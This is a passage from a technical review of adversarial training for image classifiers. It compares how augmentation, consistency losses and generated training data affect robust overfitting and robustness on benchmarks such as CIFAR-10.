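If the linear trend in the six-attack average continued, an ℓ∞-trained network with 100% accuracy under its training attack would average only 52% on the unseen attacks, and an ℓ2-trained network would average 35%. No network is near 100%, so these estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

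### Augmentation does slightly better than predicted

The benchmark's measure of unusual generalisation is the distance from the fitted line:

$$R'(f)=R_{\mathrm{unseen}}(f)-\beta\big(R_{\mathrm{seen}}(f)\big)$$

Here R_seen is network f's accuracy under the training attack, R_unseen is its average accuracy under the six unseen attacks, and β is the fitted line. A positive value means the network does better on unseen attacks than the fitted line predicts.

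Li and colleagues applied this to networks from Li and Spratling's augmentation experiments, and the two studies share two authors, so they are not independent. The table shows accuracy (%) and distance from the line in points for a Wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) and a vision transformer (ViT-B), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Augmentation | WRN, seen | WRN, unseen | WRN, distance | ViT, seen | ViT, unseen | ViT, distance |
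|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | 52.42 | 26.47 | −2.84 | 47.02 | 27.36 | 0.57 |
| Cutout | 53.31 | 27.00 | −2.74 | 49.57 | 29.74 | 1.75 |
| CutMix | 53.89 | 28.50 | −1.50 | 47.45 | 30.48 | 3.49 |
| TrivialAugment | 54.18 | 28.62 | −1.52 | 46.61 | 30.40 | 3.80 |
| AutoAugment | 55.10 | 29.06 | −1.51 | 48.11 | 30.90 | 3.60 |
| IDBH | 55.56 | 28.58 | −2.21 | 51.55 | 30.59 | 1.68 |

By these figures, each extra point under the training attack predicts about 0.47 points on the unseen ones. For the Wide ResNet, replacing random cropping with AutoAugment adds 2.68 points under the training attack, so the line predicts a gain of 1.25 points on unseen attacks. The actual gain is 2.59, about 1.3 points more than predicted. For the transformer, AutoAugment's gain exceeds the prediction by about 3 points.

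Every augmentation in the table moves both networks up relative to the line. Overfitting in the baseline is unlikely to explain this, at least for the Wide ResNet. Its 52.42% with random cropping is much closer to the 53.42% that Li and Spratling reported for an early-stopped network of this kind than to the 48.22% for a fully trained one. However, the Wide ResNet stays below the line with every augmentation. The results are also for single networks, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

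IDBH gives both networks the highest robustness under the training attack, but CutMix, TrivialAugment and AutoAugment exceed the prediction by more. On the Wide ResNet, AutoAugment is 0.46 points less accurate than IDBH on the training attack but more accurate on the unseen attacks. Tuning an augmentation for one attack, as Li and Spratling did with IDBH, may not make it the best choice for others.

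These results are for augmentation alone. They suggest that some of the gain on unseen attacks with the consistency loss comes from AutoAugment, but they do not show whether the loss itself adds to that gain.

Variation regularisation, a related penalty, discourages a network from responding differently to different perturbations of one image. In the benchmark, a ResNet-18 with this penalty averaged 31.0% on the unseen attacks, compared with 27.9% for standard AT. Its accuracy rose from 19.1% to 24.8% on the four attacks outside the ℓp norms but fell from 45.5% to 43.3% on the other two. Clean accuracy dropped from 83.4% to 72.9%. This suggests that penalising disagreement between perturbed copies can help against unfamiliar attacks, although the penalty lowered clean accuracy, which the two-view loss raises.

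Other changes to training exceeded the prediction by much more than augmentation did. Hypersphere embedding, which makes a network classify by the angles between vectors and ignore their lengths, exceeded it by 16.22 points. Networks trained directly on a perceptual distance also do well on unseen attacks. One averaged 43.3% accuracy on them, but only 28.6% under the ℓ∞ attack used to train the other networks.

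### Corrupted images

Blur, snow and digital noise also change an image, but they are not designed to fool the classifier. Tack and colleagues measured the average error over 19 such corruptions of the CIFAR-10 test images. Training without attacks gave an error of 27.02%. The table gives the errors (%) for adversarial training, where lower is better.

| Training norm | Method | Baseline | With consistency loss |
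|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Standard AT | 24.03 | 21.83 |
| ℓ∞ | TRADES | 25.50 | 23.95 |
| ℓ∞ | MART | 26.20 | 24.41 |
| ℓ2 | Standard AT | 17.81 | 15.27 |
| ℓ2 | TRADES | 20.55 | 18.21 |
| ℓ2 | MART | 21.42 | 18.38 |

The error fell in all six cases, by 1.55 to 3.04 points. This test uses no attack, so a weak attack can't have inflated the gains. With ℓ∞ standard AT, AutoAugment alone lowered the error on 13 of the 19 corruptions, and the consistency loss lowered it on all 19. Some of these corruptions, such as zoom blur, are unlike any transformation used in training.

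Higher clean accuracy accounts for part of the improvement on corrupted images. For ℓ∞ standard AT, error fell by 1.88 points on clean images and 2.20 on corrupted ones, so the network became only slightly better at handling corruption itself. In the other five cases, error fell roughly twice as much or more on corrupted images as on clean ones, which is better evidence that the network resists corruption better.

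An attacker can also perturb an image that is already corrupted. Li and colleagues applied the attack from training to images with 15 types of corruption and to four sets of new images. For the WRN-34-10, AutoAugment raised average robust accuracy on these images from 31.55% to 32.17%, a gain of 0.62 points, compared with 2.68 points on the original test images. TrivialAugment reached 32.94%, although it gained less than AutoAugment on the original images.

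Networks trained with AutoAugment or IDBH also lost unusually more robustness on noisy images than networks trained with the other augmentations tested. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is a transformation used only in those two, but they have not identified it. The consistency loss is normally used with AutoAugment, so networks trained with that loss may have the same weakness. The corruption errors above would not reveal it, because they measure accuracy on noisy images without an attack.

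## Why do augmentation and consistency reduce robust overfitting?

Researchers have not settled what causes robust overfitting, so it is uncertain how augmentation and consistency regularisation reduce it. The best-supported cause is hard training images that a network can fit only by memorising them, because removing those images raises robust accuracy on test images. Both methods plausibly make memorisation harder, but the evidence for this is indirect.

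The table compares five explanations. In an intervention, researchers change the suspected cause and observe the result. A correlation shows only that two things change together.

| Suspected cause | How augmentation would help | How consistency would help | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising hard images | Varies the details a network could memorise | Penalises predictions that depend on a detail in one view | Interventions on the images and labels |
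| Fitting images with a small loss too closely | Raises the loss on images the network already fits | Adds a penalty even when cross-entropy is low | An intervention on training |
| A classifier too strong for its attacker | Makes images harder to fit | Restricts what the classifier can fit | Mostly the timing of overfitting |
| Sharp minima | Leads to flatter minima | Leads to flatter minima | Correlations, and an intervention on the weights |
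| Loss of features shared between classes | Keeps the network using more features | Softens the training target | Correlations, and a comparison with distillation |

### Memorising hard images

Dong, Xu and colleagues suspected that one-hot labels are too confident for ambiguous images. They also showed that a network can fit attacked training images even when their labels are random, so it has enough capacity to memorise them.

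In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They argue that attacks increase the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. In a simple two-class model, an image's influence on the weights is roughly proportional to 1 − s(m), where s is the logistic function and m is the image's distance from the decision boundary. If an attack reduces m by 1, this factor rises from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image with m = 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy one with m = 4.

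In Lee and colleagues' standard adversarial training run, the learning rate fell at epoch 100. Robust accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images then began to rise, while robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images stayed the same. This is a correlation, but they also intervened by removing images from the training set.

| Training images | Clean test accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) |
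|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points, despite the smaller training set. The gain was smaller at smaller perturbation budgets, where robust overfitting is also milder. Removing more than about 20% of the images reduced the gain.

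Other interventions gave similar results:

- Assigning random labels to the 5,000 hardest images barely changed robust accuracy. Doing the same to the 5,000 easiest lowered it.
- Standard AT on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing. The 10,000 easiest gave 39.56%. Ordinary training without attacks gave clean accuracies of about 78% on either set.
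- Softening the labels of the hardest images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing them, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

The network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when it trained on them, but 0% when it did not. This result is weaker than it looks, since Lee and colleagues had selected those images because networks often get them wrong, and the selection partly explains the 0%.

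The experiment behind MART left misclassified images unattacked but kept them in the training set in clean form, and robustness fell drastically. A network can fit a clean image using features that an attacker can easily change, which it can't do if the image is removed, so this result may not contradict the findings above.

Recent theory gives some support to the idea that fitting ambiguous labels too closely is harmful. For squared loss and labels between −1 and 1, More and colleagues prove that

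$$\text{robust generalisation gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\Big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\Big)^2$$

The gap is a difference in loss, σ² is the part of the label variation that cannot be predicted from the image, and R̂ is the loss on clean training images. L is the maximum rate at which the prediction can change with the image, and ρ is the budget. With σ² = 0.25 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09 when the training loss is 0.09, and at least 0.24 when the training loss is zero. The bound applies to the gap, so it does not explain why robust test accuracy falls.

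Varied augmentation could reduce overfitting by making it harder for the network to memorise training images. In Li and Spratling's experiments, moving a Cutout square at random reduced overfitting much more than blanking the same square throughout training. But fixed transformations also reduced overfitting when they made images harder, even though the network repeatedly saw much the same altered images. The network's limited capacity to fit those images may explain that effect better than memorisation does.

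The consistency loss could work in a similar way. Suppose a network recognises a hard image by one memorised detail, and a crop removes that detail from one of the two views. The predictions will probably differ, and the loss penalises the difference. To test this, researchers could repeat the augmentation and consistency experiments without the 10,000 hardest images. If memorisation is the main cause, the gains should shrink.

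### Images with a small loss

In 2022, Yu and colleagues instead attributed robust overfitting to attacked images on which the network already has a small loss. Lee and colleagues say that their method, combined with adversarial weight perturbation, prevents the network from overfitting these images.

This account and the one based on hard images may describe the same memorised images. The two seem to conflict because easy images usually have a small loss, yet they are useful as a group. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy by 2.09 points. But a hard image also has a small loss once the network has memorised it, so the images with a small loss late in training include some that were hard at first.

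### A classifier too strong for its attacker

The 2023 paper that introduced ReBAT treats adversarial training as a game between a classifier and an attacker. When the learning rate falls, the classifier can fit finer details, while the attacker keeps the same budget and number of steps. The classifier then lowers its training loss by using features that become unreliable on attacked test images. Augmentation and consistency could restore the balance between the two by making the training images harder to fit.

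The timing supports this account, since robust overfitting usually begins when the learning rate is cut. However, Rice and colleagues saw it begin on SVHN before any cut, so a cut can't be the only trigger.

Results from different budgets are harder to interpret. Overfitting becomes worse as the budget grows to 8/255, and milder above that. Wei and colleagues find that the drop from the best checkpoint to the last shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. If a larger budget only strengthened the attacker, overfitting should become milder over the whole range. But the budget also changes how hard the training images are, so these results do not isolate the attacker's strength.

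The game account is compatible with memorisation, because a cut in the learning rate may start the overfitting and the classifier may then memorise the hardest images.

### Sharp minima

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their penalties on differences between clean and attacked predictions lead to flatter minima. They took networks trained with and without a penalty, moved the weights in a random direction, recomputed the PGD-10 attack and measured how quickly the loss rose. The loss was fairly flat for all the networks at the best checkpoint. It was sharper at the last checkpoint, but less so for networks trained with either a KL or a squared-error penalty.

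Because the experiment changed the penalty rather than flatness itself, it shows that the penalty leads to flatter minima but not that flatness causes the robustness. Lower confidence could also make the loss look flatter. When a two-class model misclassifies an image, increasing a logit gap of 10 by 10% raises the cross-entropy by about 1, while increasing a gap of 2 by 10% raises it by only 0.18. Zhang and colleagues themselves credit the consistency loss with preventing overconfidence.

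Zhang and colleagues also measured the gradients of the two parts of the loss. Cross-entropy had the larger gradient early in training, and the consistency loss had the larger one after epoch 100. Without the consistency loss, the cross-entropy gradient kept growing, which they say leads to overfitting. This is also a correlation. At a minimum of the combined loss, the gradients of its two weighted parts must cancel, so a large consistency gradient late in training shows that the consistency loss is active but not why it helps.

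Adversarial weight perturbation is a more direct test because it trains for flatness. It raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of standard AT by about 9 points in Tack and colleagues' experiments, which is good evidence that flatness, or something closely tied to it, reduces overfitting. But combining weight perturbation with the weak version of IDBH gave better results than either alone, so augmentation probably does more than flatten the loss.

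*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) proposes a theory of why augmentation leads to flatness. A small change to the input often has the same effect as a small change to the weights. If a model computes wx with w = 2 and x = 4, raising x to 4.4 gives 8.8, and so does raising w to 2.2. A model with low loss on every image near a training image should therefore also have low loss for nearby weights.

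The theory assumes that augmentation can produce every image within some distance of the original. Common augmentations do not strictly meet this condition, because a rotation or crop varies only a few random parameters, whereas a CIFAR image has 3,072 values. Yoo and Yoon instead measure what share of augmented images lie close to the original. For RandAugment on CIFAR-100, 0.60% lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 and 0.61% within 0.10, which suggests that most of these nearby images are unchanged.

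These experiments use networks without adversarial training, so they provide little evidence about robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, every network misclassified at least 98% of images under an ℓ∞ attack. The flatness results also depended on the measure used: DeepAugment, which alters images with a neural network, gave the flattest minimum by one measure but a sharper minimum than the baseline by another. With DeepAugment, error under an ℓ2 attack rose from 77.67% to 91.07%.

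### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose that a network first learns features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, then abandons them because they also raise the score of the wrong class. It comes to rely on features of a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof, and becomes easier to fool on test images.

They measure the use of shared features in three steps:

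1. For each attacked test image, calculate how much each internal feature contributes to the logit of the true class.
2. Average these contributions over all images in the class.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each pair of classes and add up the positive values.

| Budget | Score, epoch 10 | Score, best | Score, last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 (%) | Robust accuracy, best (%) | Robust accuracy, last (%) |
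|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At a budget of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes falls from about 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the last. Wei and colleagues find the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, in ℓ2 training, and in a vision transformer. But the similarity score alone is a poor guide to robustness, because at every budget in the table the last checkpoint has a lower score than the network at epoch 10 and is still more robust.

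With knowledge distillation, the score did not differ much between the best and last checkpoints. Distillation trains the network on softened labels, which allow it to keep features shared with other classes. Because changing the labels affects both the shared features and the overfitting, this comparison can't show that keeping the features is what reduces the overfitting.

Wei and colleagues support the account with a mathematical model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. When a feature is present, its value has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network gives weight w₁ to exclusive features and w₂ to shared ones. They prove that training drops the shared features above a certain budget ε₀ but keeps the exclusive ones. Working through their loss gives

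$$w_1\propto\mu-2\epsilon,\qquad w_2\propto\max\Big(0,\ \mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\epsilon\Big),\qquad \epsilon_0=\frac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)$$

The extra term σ/√π arises because the attacker targets the closer of the two rival classes, so the network can rely only on the weaker of its two shared features. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops both features once ε exceeds about 0.36.

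Wei and colleagues also prove that shared features help robust classification, but their theorem compares the true class with only one rival at a time. At ε = 0.4 in the same example, raising w₂ from zero to w₁ increases the chance that the true class outscores a given rival under attack from about 66% to 71%. Correct classification requires outscoring both rivals, and the chance of that falls from about 66% to 57%. The network in this example therefore classifies more accurately under attack when it drops the shared features. The model also has no separate training and test images, so it can't represent overfitting directly.

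A more useful test would measure the similarity score in networks trained with augmentation or with two attacked views. If this account is right, the score should stay near its peak.

### Snapshots that make different mistakes

Rebuffi and colleagues address a different part of the gain by explaining why augmentation combined with weight averaging improves on the best checkpoint. Their CutMix snapshots were equally accurate but made different mistakes. Weight averaging can combine these snapshots like an ensemble if averaging the weights has roughly the same effect as averaging the predictions.

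Rebuffi and colleagues tested ensembles by training pairs of networks independently and averaging their predictions. Two CutMix networks reached 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points more than one. Two networks trained with padding and cropping reached 55.69%. They compare this with 54.44% for a single network, a gain of 1.25 points, but that network used weight averaging. Compared with the 53.66% for a network without weight averaging, the gain is 2.03 points, still well below the gain with CutMix.

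Combining networks is an intervention, so this is good evidence that ensembles improve robustness and that CutMix makes them more useful. It does not explain why CutMix keeps robust accuracy steady.

One of their results also does not fit the idea that averaging helps most when overfitting is mild. Without augmentation, averaging raised robust accuracy by 7.47 points, from 42.27% to 49.74%, compared with 0.78 points with padding and cropping. The best checkpoint without augmentation probably comes early, when the learning rate is high and the weights change a lot from step to step, so averaging may help there mainly by smoothing out those changes.

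### Does matching attack directions cause the gain?

Tack and colleagues justify their consistency loss by observing that successful attacks usually make the network predict an image's most confusing class, which they define as the wrong class with the highest probability on the clean image. Of the attacked images that fooled their network, 77.45% were assigned to this class, compared with about 11% if the class were chosen at random from the nine wrong ones. They conclude that the direction of an attack carries information about the image, so attacks on two views of the same image should share a direction.

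This finding is a correlation, and it is unsurprising because PGD gives the most weight to the most probable wrong class. The model will therefore often classify the adversarial example as the wrong class that was most probable before the attack.

The finding also does not explain why the views must be attacked. If the useful information is the identity of the most confusing class, the clean predictions already contain it. Yet matching clean views made standard AT less robust, while matching attacked views made it more robust. This intervention shows that matching attacked views helped in that setting, but not that the attack's direction was the reason, because the consistency loss compares whole predictions.

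Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the prediction for one attacked view is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). At τ = 1, the Jensen-Shannon divergence responds to two kinds of disagreement:

- If the other prediction is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the network is equally confident in both views but the most confusing class differs. The divergence is 0.052 nats.
- If the other prediction is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the most confusing class is the same but the confidence differs. The divergence is 0.024 nats.

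The gain could come from reducing either kind of difference. To test which matters more, researchers could train one network with a penalty only on differences in the true class's probability, and another with a penalty only on differences in how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. If Tack and colleagues are right, the second penalty should provide most of the gain.

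## Are these methods still needed when training data is plentiful?

Strong augmentation is mostly unnecessary on balanced data once images are plentiful. With half a million or more generated images, robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappears, and the augmentations that had reduced it no longer raise accuracy under AutoAttack. They still help when some classes have far fewer images than others. It is still unclear whether the consistency loss between two attacked views of an image helps when data is plentiful.

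### Why extra images do the same job

During a long training run, a network sees every training image hundreds of times. Augmentation alters the image at each repeat, while a larger dataset reduces the number of repeats. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of their augmentation paper, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 500,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection to CIFAR-10. The added images had pseudo-labels, which are a classifier's guesses. The robust test accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained without these images fell soon after the learning rate did, but robust overfitting disappeared when they were included.

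Extra data also raises peak robust accuracy. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues reached 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with additional unlabelled images and 57.14% without them.

To see why augmentation achieves less, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images produced by MixUp, Cutout and CutMix and found each one's nearest neighbour in CIFAR-10 by a perceptual distance. Ideally, an augmented image would be as likely to lie near a test image as near a training image. The Tiny Images were well spread between the two sets, but the augmented images stayed close to the training set, since a method like Cutout leaves most of the original image unchanged.

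### From collected to generated images

Suitable extra photographs are not always available, so Rebuffi and colleagues also tried three generative models trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. The best was DDPM, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Its images raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, and combining them with augmentation raised it to 64.20%. Augmentation therefore added only 0.62 points, compared with the 2.93 points it had added to their best result without generated images.

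Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, a different group from the one behind RAAT, replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model called EDM. Their main design for CIFAR-10 works as follows:

1. Generate 5 million images, giving EDM the intended class each time. That class becomes the label.
2. Score every image with an ordinary classifier and keep the top 20% in each class, which leaves 1 million.
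3. Fill each training batch with 30% original and 70% generated images.
4. Train a WRN-28-10 with TRADES, weight averaging, slight label smoothing, and only crops and flips as augmentation.

An epoch still covers 50,000 images, of which 15,000 are originals, so it takes no longer than before. Over 400 epochs, training uses each original about 120 times instead of 400, and each generated image about 14 times. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 63.35 ± 0.12% over five runs.

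Wang and colleagues then varied the number of generated images. The second column is the average number of times each generated image appears in training, calculated from the batch proportions.

| Generated images | Appearances of each | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
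| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 0.3 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

The drop from the best checkpoint to the last shrinks from 9.08 points to zero at 500,000 images. The best checkpoint also improves by 8.39 points, far more than any augmentation achieved over early stopping.

Beyond 5 million generated images the gains are small, partly because a 400-epoch run uses only about 14 million images and never reaches most of a 50-million-image set. Longer training makes better use of the generated images. In runs with 20 million of them and larger batches, final accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400. Without generated images, it fell slightly, from 44.89% after 400 epochs to 44.58% after 800.

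The quality of the generated images also affects robust accuracy. With 5 denoising steps, EDM's images had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 35.54 from the originals, and robust accuracy was 57.78%. With 20 steps, the distance fell to 1.82 and robust accuracy rose to 63.35%.

### Augmentation on top of a million generated images

Wang and colleagues next compared six augmentations in the 1-million-image design.

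| Augmentation | AutoAttack (%) | Change from crop and flip (points) | PGD-40 (%) | Clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and flip | 63.35 | – | 64.61 | 91.12 |
| Cutout | 63.30 | −0.05 | 64.54 | 91.25 |
| IDBH | 63.24 | −0.11 | 64.41 | 91.08 |
| RandAugment | 63.12 | −0.23 | 64.39 | 91.14 |
| AutoAugment | 62.86 | −0.49 | 64.07 | 91.23 |
| CutMix | 62.81 | −0.54 | 64.34 | 91.08 |

None of the five methods improves on crops and flips under either attack. Cutout and IDBH score within one standard deviation of the baseline, measured over the baseline's five runs. CutMix and AutoAugment score about half a point lower, or four standard deviations, so they probably reduce robustness slightly.

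The CutMix result is the most informative because all these networks use weight averaging. Without generated data, CutMix made averaging more useful by keeping robust accuracy steady late in training, but a million generated images already do that. CutMix still has the drawback of making images harder to fit, and Wang and colleagues think a WRN-28-10 lacks the capacity to use all the generated data even without CutMix.

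The comparison covers only one network, one dataset and TRADES. Li and Spratling had tuned IDBH to each network, so a milder version might do a little better here. Wang and colleagues note that earlier papers disagree on whether CutMix works with generated data, perhaps because their implementations differ. Even the favourable result from Rebuffi and colleagues was a gain of well under a point.

### The leading results in 2026

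In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench across four tracks and found none newer than 2024. Networks modified with MeanSparse lead both main rankings. MeanSparse is applied after training and suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. With it, a WRN-94-16 reaches 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, and Swin-L, a large vision transformer, reaches 62.12% on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255.

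The CIFAR-10 robustness record rose mainly through more computation and better generated data. Bartoldson and colleagues set a new record in 2024 with 300 million generated images of higher quality than EDM's. They also studied how robustness grows with network and dataset size. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), they found that robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some attacks alter an image so much that people misread it too.

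The next advance in training came from a different type of network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, on the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues released. They report 74.97%, though their detailed table gives 74.94%.

| Network | Year | Generated images | Epochs | AutoAttack (%) |
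|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million | 2,000 | 70.69 |
| WRN-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million | 10,000 | 73.71 |
| ViT-L/2 | 2025 | 50 million | 10,000 | 74.97 |

Training on this scale takes a lot of computation. If an epoch covers 50,000 images, as in Wang and colleagues' recipe, the transformer processed 500 million images, 50 times as many as in an ordinary 200-epoch run. At the reported speed, that takes about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

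Wu and colleagues did not need early stopping and tested the last checkpoint. They also varied the share of generated images in the training data of a smaller transformer. Its accuracy under PGD-40 was 56.85% with only original images, 73.77% with 90% generated images and 73.56% with only generated images.

These recipes include little of what the earlier remedies added. Wang and colleagues use crops and flips as their default augmentation, and their recipe has one consistency term, the TRADES penalty. Wu and colleagues follow this set-up closely, and Bartoldson and colleagues also built on it. Bunzel does not report the augmentation or computation used for the two MeanSparse leaders, so it is unclear whether the ImageNet leader relied on strong augmentation.

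### Do extra loss terms still help?

The closest evidence on consistency losses comes from Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They call generated data arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far, and ask whether a diffusion model can contribute more than images. Their extra loss compares the classifier's internal features for an attacked image with a frozen diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original:

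$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}}-\lambda\cdot\cos\big(g(h_{\mathrm{attacked}}),\,h_{\mathrm{diffusion}}\big)$$

Here 𝓛_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, h is a vector of features, g is a small network that converts the classifier's features to the diffusion model's format, and λ is 1.2. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The loss resembles distillation, with the diffusion model, an image generator, as the teacher.

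Without generated images, this loss raised a WRN-34-10's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%, a gain of 2.44 points. In four settings with 1 million to 50 million generated images, the gain was between 0.55 and 1.27 points. IKL, a revised version of the KL loss, raised accuracy by 1.88 points without generated images and by 0.44 with 20 million. The networks differ between settings, but both comparisons suggest that extra loss terms still help when data is plentiful, though by a smaller amount.

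None of these studies of generated data reports a test of the loss between two attacked views. The loss would probably help little, because the large-data recipes use TRADES, the method that gained least from it in ℓ∞ training, and because it usually comes with AutoAugment, which lowered results by half a point in this setting. The second attacked view also doubles the computation per epoch, so it would have to gain more than doubling the number of epochs does. With 20 million generated images, Wang and colleagues gained 1.79 points by going from 400 to 800 epochs and 0.70 points by going from 1,200 to 2,400. A fair test would therefore give training with and without the loss the same total computation, and use only crops and flips.

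### When is data plentiful enough?

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, but adversarial training on it benefits from more. When Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the training of two pretrained networks, robust accuracy rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for a ConvNeXt-B and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a ViT-B/16. The number of images needed evidently depends on the task, so the threshold of 500,000 applies only to CIFAR-10.

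A generator also needs training images. On Tiny-ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 23.40% with a million images from an EDM trained only on that dataset, compared with 21.56% for an earlier network trained without generated data. They reached 31.30% with an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. The second run also used a larger share of generated images, but most of the difference probably comes from training the generator on far more photographs. Generated images may therefore help much less on a small, specialised dataset with no larger related dataset than they do on CIFAR-10.

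### Unevenly distributed images

Many real datasets are long-tailed, like the version of CIFAR-10 on which Yue and colleagues tested augmentation. In their main experiments, the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest. They trained with a balanced softmax loss, which multiplies each class's share of the softmax by its number of training images, n:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BSL}}=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{z_y}}{\sum_k n_k\,e^{z_k}}$$

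Suppose two classes have 5,000 and 100 images, and the network gives them equal logits. For an image of the rare class, the loss is 3.93, compared with 0.69 for ordinary cross-entropy. Training therefore pushes the rare class's logit up much harder, which offsets the small number of images.

AutoAttack confirms the gains from augmentation that their PGD-20 training curves had shown.

| Network | Added augmentation | Clean, best (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) |
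|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 68.89 | 31.78 | 26.97 |
| ResNet-18 | RandAugment | 70.86 | 34.24 | 33.44 |
| WRN-34-10 | None | 73.19 | 32.80 | 26.45 |
| WRN-34-10 | AutoAugment | 75.17 | 37.15 | 35.11 |

On both networks, the last checkpoint with augmentation is more robust than the best one without it, by 1.66 and 2.31 points. The paper's headline gain of 6.66 points compares the WRN-34-10 with RoBal, so it includes the effect of a different loss. Augmentation accounts for 4.35 of those points. All seven augmentations improved the ResNet-18's best checkpoint under AutoAttack, by 0.73 to 2.46 points, with the largest gains in the rarer classes.

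RandAugment's benefit did not rise steadily with class imbalance. It added 1.44 points when the largest class had 10 times as many images as the smallest, 1.04 at 20 times, 2.46 at 50 times and 1.99 at 100 times.

Variety mattered more than how well each transformation worked on its own. Removing the three RandAugment transformations that were clearly harmful on their own reduced accuracy from 34.24% to 32.12%. Rebuffi and colleagues had found the opposite on balanced data, where dropping the three most harmful transformations helped. Classes with few images may benefit more from any added variety.

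When data was evenly distributed but scarce, with only 10% of CIFAR-10 used for training, the consistency loss between two attacked views had its clearest advantage over adversarial weight perturbation. This result and the long-tailed ones come from reduced versions of standard benchmarks, so they may not carry over to a real collection of a few thousand medical scans. Neither experiment included generated images, which might supply some of the same variety even when the generator has little training data.
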